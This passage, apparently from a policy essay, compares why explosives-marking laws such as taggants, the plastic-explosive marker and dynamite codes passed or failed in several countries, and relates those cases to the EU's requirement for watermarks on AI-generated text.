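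Disasters explain only some marking rules. Oklahoma City killed 168 people and led only to a study, while Switzerland, the EU and China all made rules without one decisive event. Britain and Ireland changed their fuel marker mainly because fraud was costing them tax. A disaster seems to help most when the proposed mark would have been in the bomb. Lockerbie led to a treaty that put a marker in plastic explosive, the material used in that bombing. After Oklahoma City, the Senate proposed taggants for nearly every kind of explosive other than fertiliser, which was used in that bomb.

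Switzerland had only three makers, but this explains less than it seems to, because the American industry was concentrated too. When Ribicoff heard that 13 companies made most of the country's explosives, he called this "a rather small group". A small group can comply with a rule more easily, but it can also organise against one more easily. The important difference between the two countries was the variety of the trade. American companies made 400 to 500 explosive products, and mines, quarries and hobbyists all had their own reasons to object.

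Cost partly explains which rules were adopted. The package code cost almost nothing, and the marker in C-4 added little to the price of an expensive product, whereas S. 333 could have doubled the price of ANFO. But in 1996 Congress did not require taggants even in packaged high explosives, though a rule limited to them would have cost at most $41 million a year. That is less than the Office of Technology Assessment's middle estimate for S. 333, after adjusting for inflation.

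The influence of gun owners is the clearest pattern in the American cases. Whenever a proposal covered gunpowder, Congress either exempted the powder or dropped the proposal. The Swiss exempted sporting powder from the start. The Senate made a concession that ended this opposition in 1995, but three years later there was still no mandate. By then the explosives makers remained opposed, few bombers were using dynamite, and two expert committees thought the evidence inadequate. The NRA's lobbying explains why Congress did not require marking of gunpowder, and probably helps to explain the long ban on research, but it does not fully explain why Congress did not require marking of dynamite.

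Lawmakers may also kill a rule by demanding proof first. The Swiss passed a general law and corrected the coding after it failed, while the Americans asked for proof in advance and never got it. But experts thoroughly tested the marker for plastic explosives before anyone had to use it, and that rule succeeded. Demanding proof seems to do harm mainly when nobody has the money or the duty to produce it.

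The American act of 1996 offers the closest comparison because it made the marker for plastic explosives compulsory but sent the taggant for study. The same Congress made both decisions after the same bombing, so differences in the political mood can't explain the outcomes. But the marker was narrower, cheaper, easier to read and less controversial than the taggant, and it carried out a treaty that the government had already signed. Because the marker had all of these advantages, nobody can say which mattered most.

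The EU's rule does not fit the pattern of the adopted explosives rules well. It covers a very broad range of products from many makers, and text watermarks still have few readers outside the companies that make them. In those respects it is closer to S. 333 than to the treaty. In other ways it resembles the Swiss law. Its wording is general, it leaves the choice of mark to the provider, and it was one article in a much larger act that gave companies many other things to worry about. The marks also cost little to add, and most users have no organisation like the NRA to speak for them.

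S. 333 was also an omnibus bill, so putting a marking rule in a larger law does not guarantee that it will pass. The EU also avoided one American difficulty by requiring providers to build the detectors, whereas ATF's supporters had to ask Congress to fund research on machines that did not exist, and a single subcommittee could refuse the request.

China's rules rely partly on labels that people can read without a detector. In that respect they are closer to the code on a dynamite cartridge, the one marking rule for commercial explosives that Congress passed with relatively little trouble.
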